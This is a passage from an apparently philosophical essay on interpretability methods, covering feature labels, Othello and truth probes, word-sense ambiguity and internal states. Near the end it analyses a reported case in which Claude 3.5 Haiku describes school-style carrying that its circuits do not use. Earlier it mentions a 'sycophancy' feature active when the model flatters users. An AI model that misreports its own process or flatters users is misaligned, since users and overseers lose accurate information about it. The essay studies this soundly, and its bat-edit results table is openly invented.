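To test whether a model uses information about a property Z, Harding asks for an edit that makes that information less certain and leaves all other information unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose that after the words "The man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If an edit to the information about grammatical number changes these to 50 per cent each, the model was using that information. If the edit instead makes the model give "was" 99 per cent, the output has changed, but the change does not show that the model was using information about number.

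Harding's example of misrepresentation is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which the early model BERT wrongly classifies as ungrammatical. One explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter edits the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and leaves the rest unchanged. If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation misrepresented the word. If it doesn't, the explanation fails, at least for that part of the network.

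### The Golden Gate Bridge feature, step by step

Harding's criteria can help assess the evidence for the bridge feature. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at once. Researchers could interpret just under half of the units, and they relied on Claude to do so, a method Chalmers considers questionable.

The feature carries some information about the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures, so it isn't merely tracking the letters in "Golden Gate". But Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate it. To find out how much it carries about this particular bridge, an experimenter would have to compare its activation on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge with its activation on passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, and on passages about San Francisco that mention no bridges.

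The evidence that the model uses the feature is that it kept talking about the bridge when experimenters amplified the feature. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary conversations, since the experimenters had raised its activity far above the normal level. In Harding's test, the experimenter would instead remove the information and ask which bridge crosses the entrance to San Francisco Bay. If the model relies on the information, its answer should get worse, while its answers about the city's cable cars should stay as good as before. If the answer about the bridge didn't get worse, the result would be hard to interpret, because later layers may contain back-up mechanisms that hide the effect of the edit.

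The last criterion is the most useful for checking the label. Suppose a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge activates the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", and Claude then places the Brooklyn Bridge in California. If Claude answered "New York" after an experimenter reduced the activation, that would be good evidence that the feature had misrepresented the Brooklyn Bridge as the Golden Gate Bridge. But suppose Claude had answered "New York" all along, and reducing the activation only made it worse at describing the towers and cables. Then "large suspension bridge" would be a better label, and the activation would not have been an error.

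So the criteria can count against a label that seemed natural to a researcher from the examples, but they don't always rule out all the labels except one. Harding acknowledges that they offer little guidance on how to fix determinate content. If two properties nearly always occur together, and no edit can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, she thinks it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. She also deliberately avoids the question of whether models represent the world, by letting the experimenter specify the task. A feature could therefore meet all three criteria and still represent passages about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. Deciding between those two requires a further condition, such as that training kept the state because it carried information about the bridge.

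A feature's label can also be wrong because it describes the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents. Another unit in the same autoencoder, labelled "sycophancy", is active when Claude flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this unit may correspond to a trait of the model rather than a concept it uses.

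### From a concept to a claim

Even if "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label, a researcher can't tell from it which claim about the bridge the model is making. The same concept could be active whether the model outputs that the bridge is open or that it is closed. Chalmers therefore wants what he calls propositional interpretability, which would identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. He imagines a "thought log" for a chess-playing system. One entry might be the goal of winning, and the next a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win.

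Autoencoders are not well suited to detecting propositions, because no dictionary could have a separate entry for each one. Chalmers is more encouraged by a 2024 experiment by Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to detect names in a model's activations, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Combining the three gave propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". If a model has read that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, a list of active concepts would include both people and both countries but not who lives where, which the third probe adds. But the method's vocabulary is small and fixed in advance, so it is still a long way from a thought log.

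Chalmers also faces the problem that identical models on Earth and Twin Earth would produce identical logs. He suggests that an interpreter could include facts about the environment or settle for "narrow content", which depends only on what is inside the system. A log of narrow content would contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". This may be enough to predict what a model will do, but it would not show whether "water" in its output refers to H₂O or XYZ.

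### Reading and altering a board

Experimenters can test a label much more strictly in a board game, because they know the true state of the board after every move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players alternately place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. A disc may change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

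Li and colleagues trained a small transformer with eight layers on 20 million random legal games. Each move was one token, such as "E3", and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

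The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, had error rates of at least 20 per cent. Probes with one extra layer of computation had an error rate of 1.7 per cent in the seventh layer of the trained network, compared with 26.2 per cent in the same layer of an untrained one. The trained network had therefore made information about the board available to the probes that the moves alone did not.

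Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's activations until the probe reported a different board, for example one with a black disc in place of a white one. They checked whether the network's predictions matched the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions that could occur in a real game, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the adjustment. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised moves for those positions, because it had never encountered a game that led to them.

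These results are much stronger evidence for a label than a list of strongly activating examples. The activations carry information about the board, and the network uses it to predict moves. When the activations are edited to misrepresent the board, the predictions change as one would expect from a false belief about it. If "black disc on E6" had been a completely arbitrary label, changing the state to "white disc on E6" would not have produced the right new moves in so many positions.

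The label was still not quite right. The later paper *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well on the same network if they look for "my disc" and "my opponent's disc", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe that has access to m and t gives each case a score:

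score = a·m + b·t + k

The two black cases score k + a + b and k − a − b, and the two white cases score k + a − b and k − a + b. Both pairs add up to 2k, so the probe can't score both black cases above some cut-off and both white cases below it. A more complex probe can work out the colour by multiplying m by t, even if no state in the network represents the colour. The first probes had probably done some of the computation that the experimenters credited to the network.

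Cappelen and Dever could treat this as confirming their argument, because the experimenters had used categories that were natural to them. But a further experiment exposed the mistake, and the new label explains why the simple probes had failed, so it was not just another choice by the experimenters. Harding would say that a probe should plausibly stand in for how the rest of the network reads the activations, and there is some evidence that networks often read them linearly.

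Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested more directly how much a probe contributes to its results. They trained a model on short programs for moving through a grid, then probed its activations for the intermediate positions that a program would produce. Next, they gave the same commands different meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same activations. If the model had stored only the commands, and the probe had learned what they do, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the old ones. The new probes did worse, so the model's own states must have been better suited to the original meanings.

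Later work has strengthened the Othello result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and found very similar features across the models. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a peculiarity of one small network. Language models may not represent bats as tidily, because Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the moves in a legal game determine what is on the board.

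### Probes for truth

Truth is a much harder label to test. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when an internal state counts as something like a belief. The state would have to mark sentences as true or false, and the model would have to use the mark in deciding what to output. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

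- accuracy: the marks are mostly correct on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer
- coherence: the marks fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both come out true, and rewording a sentence makes no difference
- uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and other subjects
- use: the marks help to determine the output in the way that beliefs would

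Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion. They omit her third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, as redundant because a system that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark one incorrectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann's main evidence that accuracy is not enough comes from probes that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023. The probes did very well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". In an earlier paper, they noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

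A probe could fail like this if it had learned to detect something that matches truth only in sentences without "not". For example, a probe that responds to whether the words "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together would give the right answer for "Paris is the capital of France" and the wrong one for its negation. On equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, it would be right half the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences. But it shows how a probe can be accurate on every sentence an experimenter has thought of and still have the wrong label.

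Adding negations to a set of clear, settled facts is easy, but it is harder to remove everything else that correlates with truth in that set. For instance, nearly all such facts are easy to verify online, and most people in Western countries probably believe them.

A different approach is to look for coherence, which has the advantage that the experimenter needn't know which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues took roughly this approach in 2022, and part of the idea is that the probabilities for a sentence S and its negation should add up to 1:

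p(S) + p(not S) = 1

Properties other than truth also satisfy this equation. For example, a state that marked sentences as true or false in a world where Paris is in Spain would give "Paris is in France" a probability of 0 and "Paris is not in France" a probability of 1. Its probabilities would be coherent but often wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein report that this method was also fragile when they tested it on negated sentences.

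They also mention some weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true sentences from false ones can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. But uniformity is required partly for the interpreter's benefit. A model might track truth in several ways, which would make its states harder to interpret but no less about truth.

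Showing that a model uses an internal state as a belief requires intervening on that state. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends an umbrella to a user who is going out in the rain and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If editing the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper instead, the state was functioning as a belief. Marks and Tegmark did something similar by changing the supposed truth state while a model classified sentences as true or false. One such test doesn't settle much, because the effect of a belief depends on what else is going on in the system. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but say different things.

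The experiments with truth probes failed to establish that the probes' label was correct, while those with Othello probes largely succeeded after one correction. The philosophical theory was much the same in both cases. The difference was that the Othello experimenters could generate any position, including impossible ones, and predict which moves each edit should produce.

### Whether there is only one right set of features

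All of these tests start from a feature that someone has already picked out. Researchers have recently asked whether someone else using the same method would have picked out the same one.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting weights, and found that many of the features in one had no counterpart in another. The toy model shows one way this could happen. Its dictionary rebuilt an activation as (1.76, 5, 1.32) from two directions, with coefficients of 2.2 and 5. A different dictionary might contain the single direction (0.32, 0.92, 0.24), which is approximately that vector scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying it by 5.46 gives almost the same result. The penalty on the coefficients is then proportional to 5.46 instead of 7.2, so training might even be more likely to produce the second dictionary if activations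 like this one are common. If the researcher had labelled the first two directions "flying mammals" and "windows", she would label the new one something like "bats in windows", and she'd no longer have a feature for flying mammals that was active at "bat".

The same problem affects circuits, which are sets of connected components that researchers isolate to explain some behaviour. Also in 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks and found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

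Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in the same year that a researcher can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps can be. They even obtained a perfect fit for a language task with networks that had random weights and could not do the task. This resembles pairing a model's states with arbitrary objects, except that here the match also passes intervention tests.

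The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Harding describes a check that helps to enforce this, in which researchers assign the labels at random and retrain the probe. If the probe can still learn them, it is powerful enough to memorise, and its success with the real labels means little. But the restriction to simple mappings also needs a justification. The best one is that the rest of the network reads its activations in a similarly simple way, which researchers have to establish for each model.

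Non-uniqueness doesn't show that the features are unreal. One map of a country may divide it into counties and another into river basins, and both can be accurate. The seven Othello models also agreed closely, so in some domains one set of features seems to fit the network better than the others. But a researcher can't treat one of two equally good dictionaries as giving *the* content of a state. If one has a feature for flying mammals and the other has a feature for bats in windows, she can't use either label by itself to say what "bat" means. She would need a finding that holds under both, for example that the model gets worse at continuing a story about bats whenever an edit removes the information about animals.

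This strengthens Cappelen and Dever's second argument, which is the one that withstands criticism. An activation pattern and a label that seems apt to a person are not enough for content, and a good probe score or even a successful intervention may not be enough either. But the argument doesn't support their heading for it, that mechanistic interpretability "can't help us discover" the mental states of models. The Othello experiments did help, once there were criteria for interpreting the results. Their first argument shows that a rule can govern what a model does without appearing in its activations, but it gives no reason to ignore a representation that does appear there and that the model demonstrably uses.

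## Whether internal states settle which reading an ambiguous output has

The chatbot's word "bat" is a harder case than a square on the Othello board. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that a model has the same vector for "bat" whichever kind is meant, and that even a whole sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window" has the same encoding in every context. If they are right, no internal state could settle which kind of bat the output is about.

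### One vector at the start and many afterwards

The claim about "bat" is true of the input embedding. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes what a fixed vector of this kind can contain, following a model by Sanjeev Arora and collaborators. The vector for a word is roughly an average of hypothetical vectors for its senses, weighted by how common each sense is:

v(bat) ≈ p(animal) · v(animal) + p(equipment) · v(equipment)

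In the toy model, the average activations were (3, 1, 2) for the animal sense and (−1, 1, −1) for the other sense. If 40 per cent of uses name the animal, the average over all uses is (0.6, 1, 0.2). This vector combines both senses, so it can't show which one a particular occurrence has.

In later layers, attention can bring information from nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" to the position of "bank", as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

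Researchers first studied this closely in BERT. *Shades of meaning* (2023) examined how its vectors for ambiguous words change with the surrounding text. Earlier, Loureiro and Jorge's *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (2019) averaged BERT's activations over labelled examples of each sense, then gave every new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. This was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for always choosing a word's most common sense. The dictionary draws very fine distinctions, so the result probably understates how well BERT separates "bat" the animal from "bat" the sports equipment. But BERT also reads the words after "bat", which a chatbot can't do when it prints the word.

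In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied three models that process text only from left to right, as chatbots do. The newest two, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, are from 2024. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between each ambiguous word's activations in two sentences. For words with unrelated senses, the median distance in Qwen was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. The model's next-word predictions moved steadily further apart over the same layers.

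A word's position in a sentence also affects its activation, so they compared these distances with those for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.55 for the ambiguous words and 0.22 for the reordered ones. Position therefore can't explain the whole difference, but topic could. The reordered sentences contain the same words, whereas a sentence about a river and a sentence about money differ in many ways besides the sense of "bank". A better comparison would use a word with the same sense in two settings, such as "violin" in a shop and at a concert.

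Probes test for word sense more directly. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using texts in which annotators had labelled word senses. The probes did worse in the middle layers than in the early ones, and partly recovered later. This result and the finding that the two senses are furthest apart in the middle layers can both be true, because how well a probe separates two senses does not depend only on the distance between them. For example, the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine distance of only 0.005, yet a probe that uses the second number separates them perfectly.

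Another kind of probe detects whether a sentence is ambiguous. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that such probes failed on the first layer, where context has not yet had any effect. By layer 6, probes reading the activation at the sentence's last noun were 83 per cent accurate in Llama-3 and 93 per cent accurate in Gemma. A model could contain this information without having selected a sense, just as a reader can notice that a sentence is ambiguous without deciding what it means.

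So the claim that a model has one vector for "bat" is false beyond the first step. The claim about whole sentences is closer to the truth. If a chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window" as its first words on two occasions, after exactly the same prompt, its activations will be the same both times, apart from small rounding differences, because they depend only on its input. Sita, however, can see the window, so she could say the sentence about an animal on one day and about sports equipment on another.

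### Tokens, names and pronouns

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that tokenising destroys information about which units are meaningful. "Bat" is usually a single token, but their subway example breaks "Jackson" into "Ja", "ck" and "son". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's early and middle layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of the whole word, even when the split is unnatural or the word contains a typo. When they gave this representation to the model as a single input vector, the model could handle it as that word, although it had never received the word in this form during training. This is good evidence that models recover the information lost in tokenising.

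When a text names several people, a model also has to keep track of which facts belong to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found directions in the activations that seemed to mark a name and a place as belonging together. When they swapped the marks on the two names, the models tended to put each person in the other's city. When they also swapped the marks on the places, the original answers returned. If the first swap had merely confused the models, the second would not have undone its effect.

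On pronouns, Beckmann and Queloz say only that some attention heads might link them to their antecedents. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) provides some experimental evidence from older models that fill in a missing word. Its method suits pairs such as "The bat didn't fit in the bag because it was too long" and the same sentence ending in "too small", where the changed word changes what "it" refers to. The experimenters swapped internal states between two contexts and measured how much the model's preference for the correct referent changed. They used the results to trace how information travels from the decisive word to where the model makes its prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's sentence about Sita, Maya and the red glasses is a harder test, because its text doesn't point to one answer as the text of these pairs does.

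The same goes for the name "Muhammad". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has one vector for the name, and so can't separate the boxer from a man who wants to know his credit score. The studies above don't test two people with the same name in one context. Feng and Steinhardt's texts used different names, so the models could have relied partly on spelling. But Beckmann and Queloz's mechanism doesn't need different spellings. If "Golden Gate" comes shortly before "bridge", attention can make the activation at "bridge" specific to that bridge. Attention could use an earlier "heavyweight champion" or "account 4471" in the same way, to make the activation at "Muhammad" specific to one man.

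A direct test would give a model records for two customers called Muhammad, with scores of 640 and 710, and ask it to write to each. The researcher would take the activation at the name in the first letter and insert it at the name in the second. If the second letter then reported 640 instead of 710, and nothing else changed, the model would have distinct states for the two men and would be using them. That would refute the objection's factual premise. It would not show that the state determines which man the name refers to, because the account number in the letter might do that.

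### A rhyme chosen before the line

Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so the intention has to come before the word. The best-known evidence that a model can represent a word well before writing it comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

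Features that the researchers had labelled "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model did not write most of the second line before it chose a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, so the model was not simply storing an ending for later.

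This is a serious problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model's only implicit intention is to predict the next token. The state concerned a word several tokens away, and changing it changed what the model did before reaching that word. If an implicit intention is just a representation connected to behaviour in this way, the model had one about that later word.

But it may not have been the kind of intention they need. In their example, Sita says that a flying mammal is stuck in the window because she thinks so. A feature labelled "rabbit" is not a thought that anything is the case. Someone writing a couplet can choose "rabbit" for its sound before deciding what to say about rabbits. Because the model learned to rhyme from text, the planned state might even be about the string "rabbit" rather than the animal.

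An ambiguous rhyme would help separate these possibilities. Suppose one prompt is "The caver crept in with a lamp on his hat" and another is "The captain walked out to the crease in his hat", and the model ends both couplets with "bat". (Lindsey and colleagues did not run this experiment.) The planned state should be much the same at the end of both first lines if it represents only the string, but should differ if it represents a sense. In the second case, inserting the cricket state after the caving line should produce a line about cricket equipment. A positive result would show that a sense was in place before the word, which is the part of the definition that matters for "bat", though it would not show that the model intended to make a claim.

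### Exchanging the state behind "bat"

Scott and colleagues ran a test close to this one on ordinary prose. They used pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", with the ambiguous word in the same position. They replaced the activation at that word in one sentence with the activation from the other, then compared the model's ten most likely next tokens with those for the source sentence. In Qwen, the overlap for words with unrelated senses was 0.23 to 0.24 after a swap in the early layers, 0.66 to 0.69 in the middle layers and 0.95 in the late layers.

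The early figure means that the swap had little effect, because the experiment used pairs whose top ten predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 to begin with. The late figure is less impressive than it looks, because replacing an activation just before the network turns it into a prediction more or less replaces the prediction. The middle figure is more informative, because many layers still had to process the inserted activation together with the original context.

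However, the swap changed more than the word's sense, because it replaced the whole activation, including whatever the model had stored about the topic and the grammar. Some pairs also used the word as a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, as in "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight". A noun and a verb need different next words whatever they mean. The only pair with "bat", about a brown bat that hangs upside down and a wooden bat that hits balls, failed the researchers' checks for every model.

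A better experiment on the chatbot's sentence would change less and look further ahead. The following example and its results are invented. A researcher writes many short openings that favour the animal, such as "I can hear squeaking and flapping upstairs", and many that favour the equipment, such as "The boys are playing cricket upstairs". After each one she adds "A", the word just before "bat". She then finds a direction by subtracting one group's average activation at "A" in a middle layer from the other's, as in the toy model, but before "bat" appears in the text.

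Next she uses an opening that favours neither reading, such as "Something is wrong upstairs." She changes the activation at the next word, "A", only along the direction she has found, until its value along that direction matches the average for one group. She then supplies "bat is stuck in the window" and lets the model write two more sentences. She repeats this 100 times per condition and asks people who don't know about the edits whether each continuation is about an animal or equipment.

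| Opening | Edit at "A" | Animal | Equipment | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | none | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Neutral | towards animal | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| Neutral | towards equipment | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Squeaking | none | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Squeaking | towards equipment | 93 | 4 | 3 |

These results would mean that a state from before the word influenced how the model continued after it. That is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say about Sita, whose concept of the animal leads her to say "bat" and would lead her to mention wings next. The researcher would also have to check that the edit didn't make "bat" very unlikely. If the model would now be more likely to print "ball", she has forced it to use a word that the edited state would not normally produce.

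She might find instead that editing "A" has no effect, while the same kind of edit at "bat" changes the continuation. The model would then select a sense only after the word was in the text. This would count against an implicit intention, because nothing that led to the word would have selected one kind of bat. It would also be a problem for Stone and Stojnić's idea that the entry that controls a word's production determines which word it is. A theory based on the state resulting from the word would be unaffected.

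If neither edit had any effect, she could conclude very little, because her direction might be wrong or the model might store the same information at several other positions. If a random change of the same size shifted the readings as much, she could conclude little from the numbers in the table either. She should also exchange activations between two openings that favour the same sense, which should not change the reading.

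### When the text already settles the reading

The last two rows of the table suggest an objection to the whole approach. After an opening about squeaking and flapping, the model nearly always goes on to write about an animal, whether or not anyone edits its internal state. Readers who know nothing about activations also take "bat" to mean the animal. The text therefore seems to determine what the word means, and the internal state would only be evidence of that meaning.

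The way a transformer works makes this objection stronger. For a given model, the activation h at a word is a function of the text up to and including that word:

h = g(text)

So if the reading depends on h, it also depends on the text. A researcher who only observes the model will never see h differ while the text so far stays the same. Sampling adds randomness, but it affects later activations only by changing the text. Every study of word senses described above created different states by giving a model different sentences.

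This doesn't prove that the state is only a sign. A question can cause Sita to think of an animal, and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view her thought still determines what she means by her answer. The same could be true of the model's state. Deciding between the two views requires cases in which the text and the state support different readings.

In some cases, the reading of an ambiguous word depends on words that come later. The first experiment by Scott and colleagues includes the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The two sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so in a left-to-right model the activation at that word must be the same in both. The pair therefore can't help to show that the model separates the senses at that word, although the researchers kept it for all three models. If a model wrote the sentence itself, it might give "writing" a much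 higher probability than "pigs" after "I need a pen for", and the sampling procedure might still pick "pigs". Nearly everyone would then say that "pen" means an enclosure. The later text can explain this reading, but the states that led to "pen" can't, because everything in the network up to the choice of "pigs" would have been the same if the procedure had picked "writing".

Even if the new activation that the network computes at "pigs" fits an enclosure, it can't be an intention that led to "pen", because it comes after that word. It also depends on the same text that readers use to interpret the word.

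In other cases, researchers change the internal state but not the text. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, did this with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They found directions for the two senses of "bat" by comparing the program's encodings of the word in ambiguous prompts with those in prompts about fruit bats and baseball bats. Then they removed the animal part from the encoding of "bat" and added the sports part, without changing the encodings of the other words.

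With the prompt "a bat", all 30 unedited images showed only the animal. After the edit, 16 showed only sports equipment, 8 showed both, 2 showed only the animal and 4 showed neither. An edit in the other direction increased the number of images that showed only the animal from 4 to 18 for "a boy holds a black bat". So an internal state can control which sense of a word a system acts on, even when the prompt stays the same. But the system was acting on a word that someone else had written. If a user asks for a bat and wants a picture of cricket equipment, an edit that produces an animal makes the program misinterpret her request without changing what she wrote.

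One of their prompts shows that text and internal state can favour different readings without any edit. Many people would probably take "a bat and a baseball fly through the air" to be about sport, because of the word "baseball", but the program drew only the animal in 22 of 30 images and only the equipment in 4. The word "fly" may have influenced the program more than it influences most readers. If a chatbot had printed that sentence and had a state matching those images, its state would favour a reading that the surrounding words, as people use them, make less likely.

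White and Cotterell suggest that the encoding of an ambiguous word such as "bat" contains both senses at once, which would explain why some generated images show an animal and a piece of equipment together. They argue that a translation program can't convey both senses at once, because French has different words for the two and the program must pick one. This argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that prints "bat" in English. The same token serves for both senses, so the model could print the whole sentence without its internal state settling on one.

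Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a similar case, in which a speaker, Sita, knows that the thing in the window is one kind of bat or the other but not which. They think it would be very odd for her simply to say "A bat is stuck in the window." For a language model, this might be quite ordinary. If so, after a neutral opening, neither the text nor the model's internal state would determine which reading the sentence has, and it probably has neither reading until the model writes more.

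The remaining case is neutral text from a model whose internal state favors one reading. Suppose developers train one model mostly on wildlife guides and another mostly on cricket reports, and both print the chatbot's sentence after "Something is wrong upstairs." One model has a strong state for the animal and the other for the equipment. Someone who thinks that intentions or internal roles select the sense can say that the two models have made different claims. Someone who thinks that only text and convention can select it will say that neither model has made a definite claim, and that the states merely help to predict what each will write next. The "bat" experiment could show which state each model has and how strongly it affects the continuation, but both sides would accept those results, so they wouldn't settle the disagreement.

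## What to conclude when the output and the internal states disagree

The states for the animal and the equipment each match an English meaning of "bat", so it makes sense to ask whether they determine which meaning the word has in the output. Other internal states match no meaning that the output could have. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

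The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, here at around 92. The other produces the exact last digit, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its output was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers did not find it in the network.

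Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to add without such a guide. If so, its training need not have connected the two skills.

### Whether the explanation is false

The obvious conclusion is that the reply is false. The researchers asked how the model had got its answer, and the reply is in the first person and the past tense, so most readers will take it as a report of what the system did.

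The model's reply can be read in two ways that avoid this verdict. It could be a justification, which people sometimes give when asked "How did you get that?" A pupil who remembers that 36 and 59 make 95 may still write out the working to prove that she is right. If the model's reply is a justification, it is a good one, because the steps do lead to 95. Someone could also argue that "I" refers to a character, the helpful assistant whose lines the network writes. The reply would then be a kind of fiction and wouldn't conflict with what the circuits do. English sentences can be used in both ways, but neither reading suits a user who wants to know how the system does arithmetic.

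A more radical proposal is that the reply is about the circuits. Perhaps "carried the 1" means, in this output, that the network combined a rough size with an exact last digit, in which case the reply is true. This is hard to believe, for a reason that counts against any linking premise that would allow it.

### Why a misreport needs a meaning of its own

Let S be a sentence and E the internal state that caused it. Let m(S) be what the sentence claims and c(E) what the state represents. A very broad linking premise would be

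m(S) = c(E)

To show that a model has misreported its workings, a researcher compares what its sentence means with what its circuits do, so she has to know the meaning first. If she had to read the meaning off the same circuits, the two would always agree, and no model could misreport how it works. Anyone who thinks that Claude misreported its method has therefore already assumed that the meaning of its reply comes from something other than those circuits.

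This argument needs a qualification, because the circuits that did the sum may not have caused the explanation. If E is a separate state that wrongly represents the model as having carried the 1, then under the premise the reply has its ordinary meaning and is an honest mistake, false because E is wrong.

If a sentence took its content from the internal state that helped cause it, the two could not differ in content. Suppose Sita knows that the thing stuck in the window is a kite, and she teases her brother by telling him it is a bat. Her belief about the kite helped cause the sentence, because it gave her the idea of teasing him. If the sentence took its content from that belief, it would mean that the thing is a kite, and she would have told him the truth.

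A defender could reply that the relevant state is the thought Sita wants her brother to have, which does concern a bat. This accounts for the lie, but several states caused her sentence, and the defender needs a reason to pick this one. The reason can't be that this state matches what the sentence means in English, since the premise was supposed to explain that meaning. A better reason is that Sita intends to communicate this thought, but convention limits which thoughts she can communicate with "bat".

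The premise therefore has to be the narrower one that an internal state may help to select among the readings that the public language makes available for a sentence in its context, but can't add a reading. The chatbot's sentence about the window can be read as a claim about an animal or about sports equipment. "I carried the 1" may be readable as either a report or a justification, and perhaps an internal state could help decide between them. It can't be read as a claim about combining a rough size with a last digit, so the circuits can't give it that meaning, though they can make it false.

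### What someone who denies the output any meaning can say

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept all of Anthropic's measurements and still deny that the model misreported anything. In their view, the reply is false only under the pretence that a competent speaker wrote it. The argument from misreporting doesn't refute this view, because it shows only that anyone who calls the reply false must interpret it, and a reader can do that while merely pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

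A weaker form of the limit on the linking premise still holds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that some readings of an output are wiser than others because they make it relevant and informative. Reading the reply as a description of the two parallel paths would do this. But a user could find that reading only by tracing the circuits, and then she would no longer need the reply, so the wise reading for anyone who has only the text is the English one.

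Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to deny that the model had made a mistake about arithmetic. If an ant's trail spelled out "I carried the 1", the sentence would be false under the same pretence, but nobody would say that the ant had made such a mistake. On either view, a user shouldn't rely on the reply to learn how the system adds.

### Four sources of a mismatch

If we accept that the reply has its ordinary meaning, we still have to explain why it doesn't match the model's circuits. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a different experimental result.

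| What happened | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The researchers mislabelled the features, and the model did carry the 1 | Changing the supposed last-digit state also changes the tens digit |
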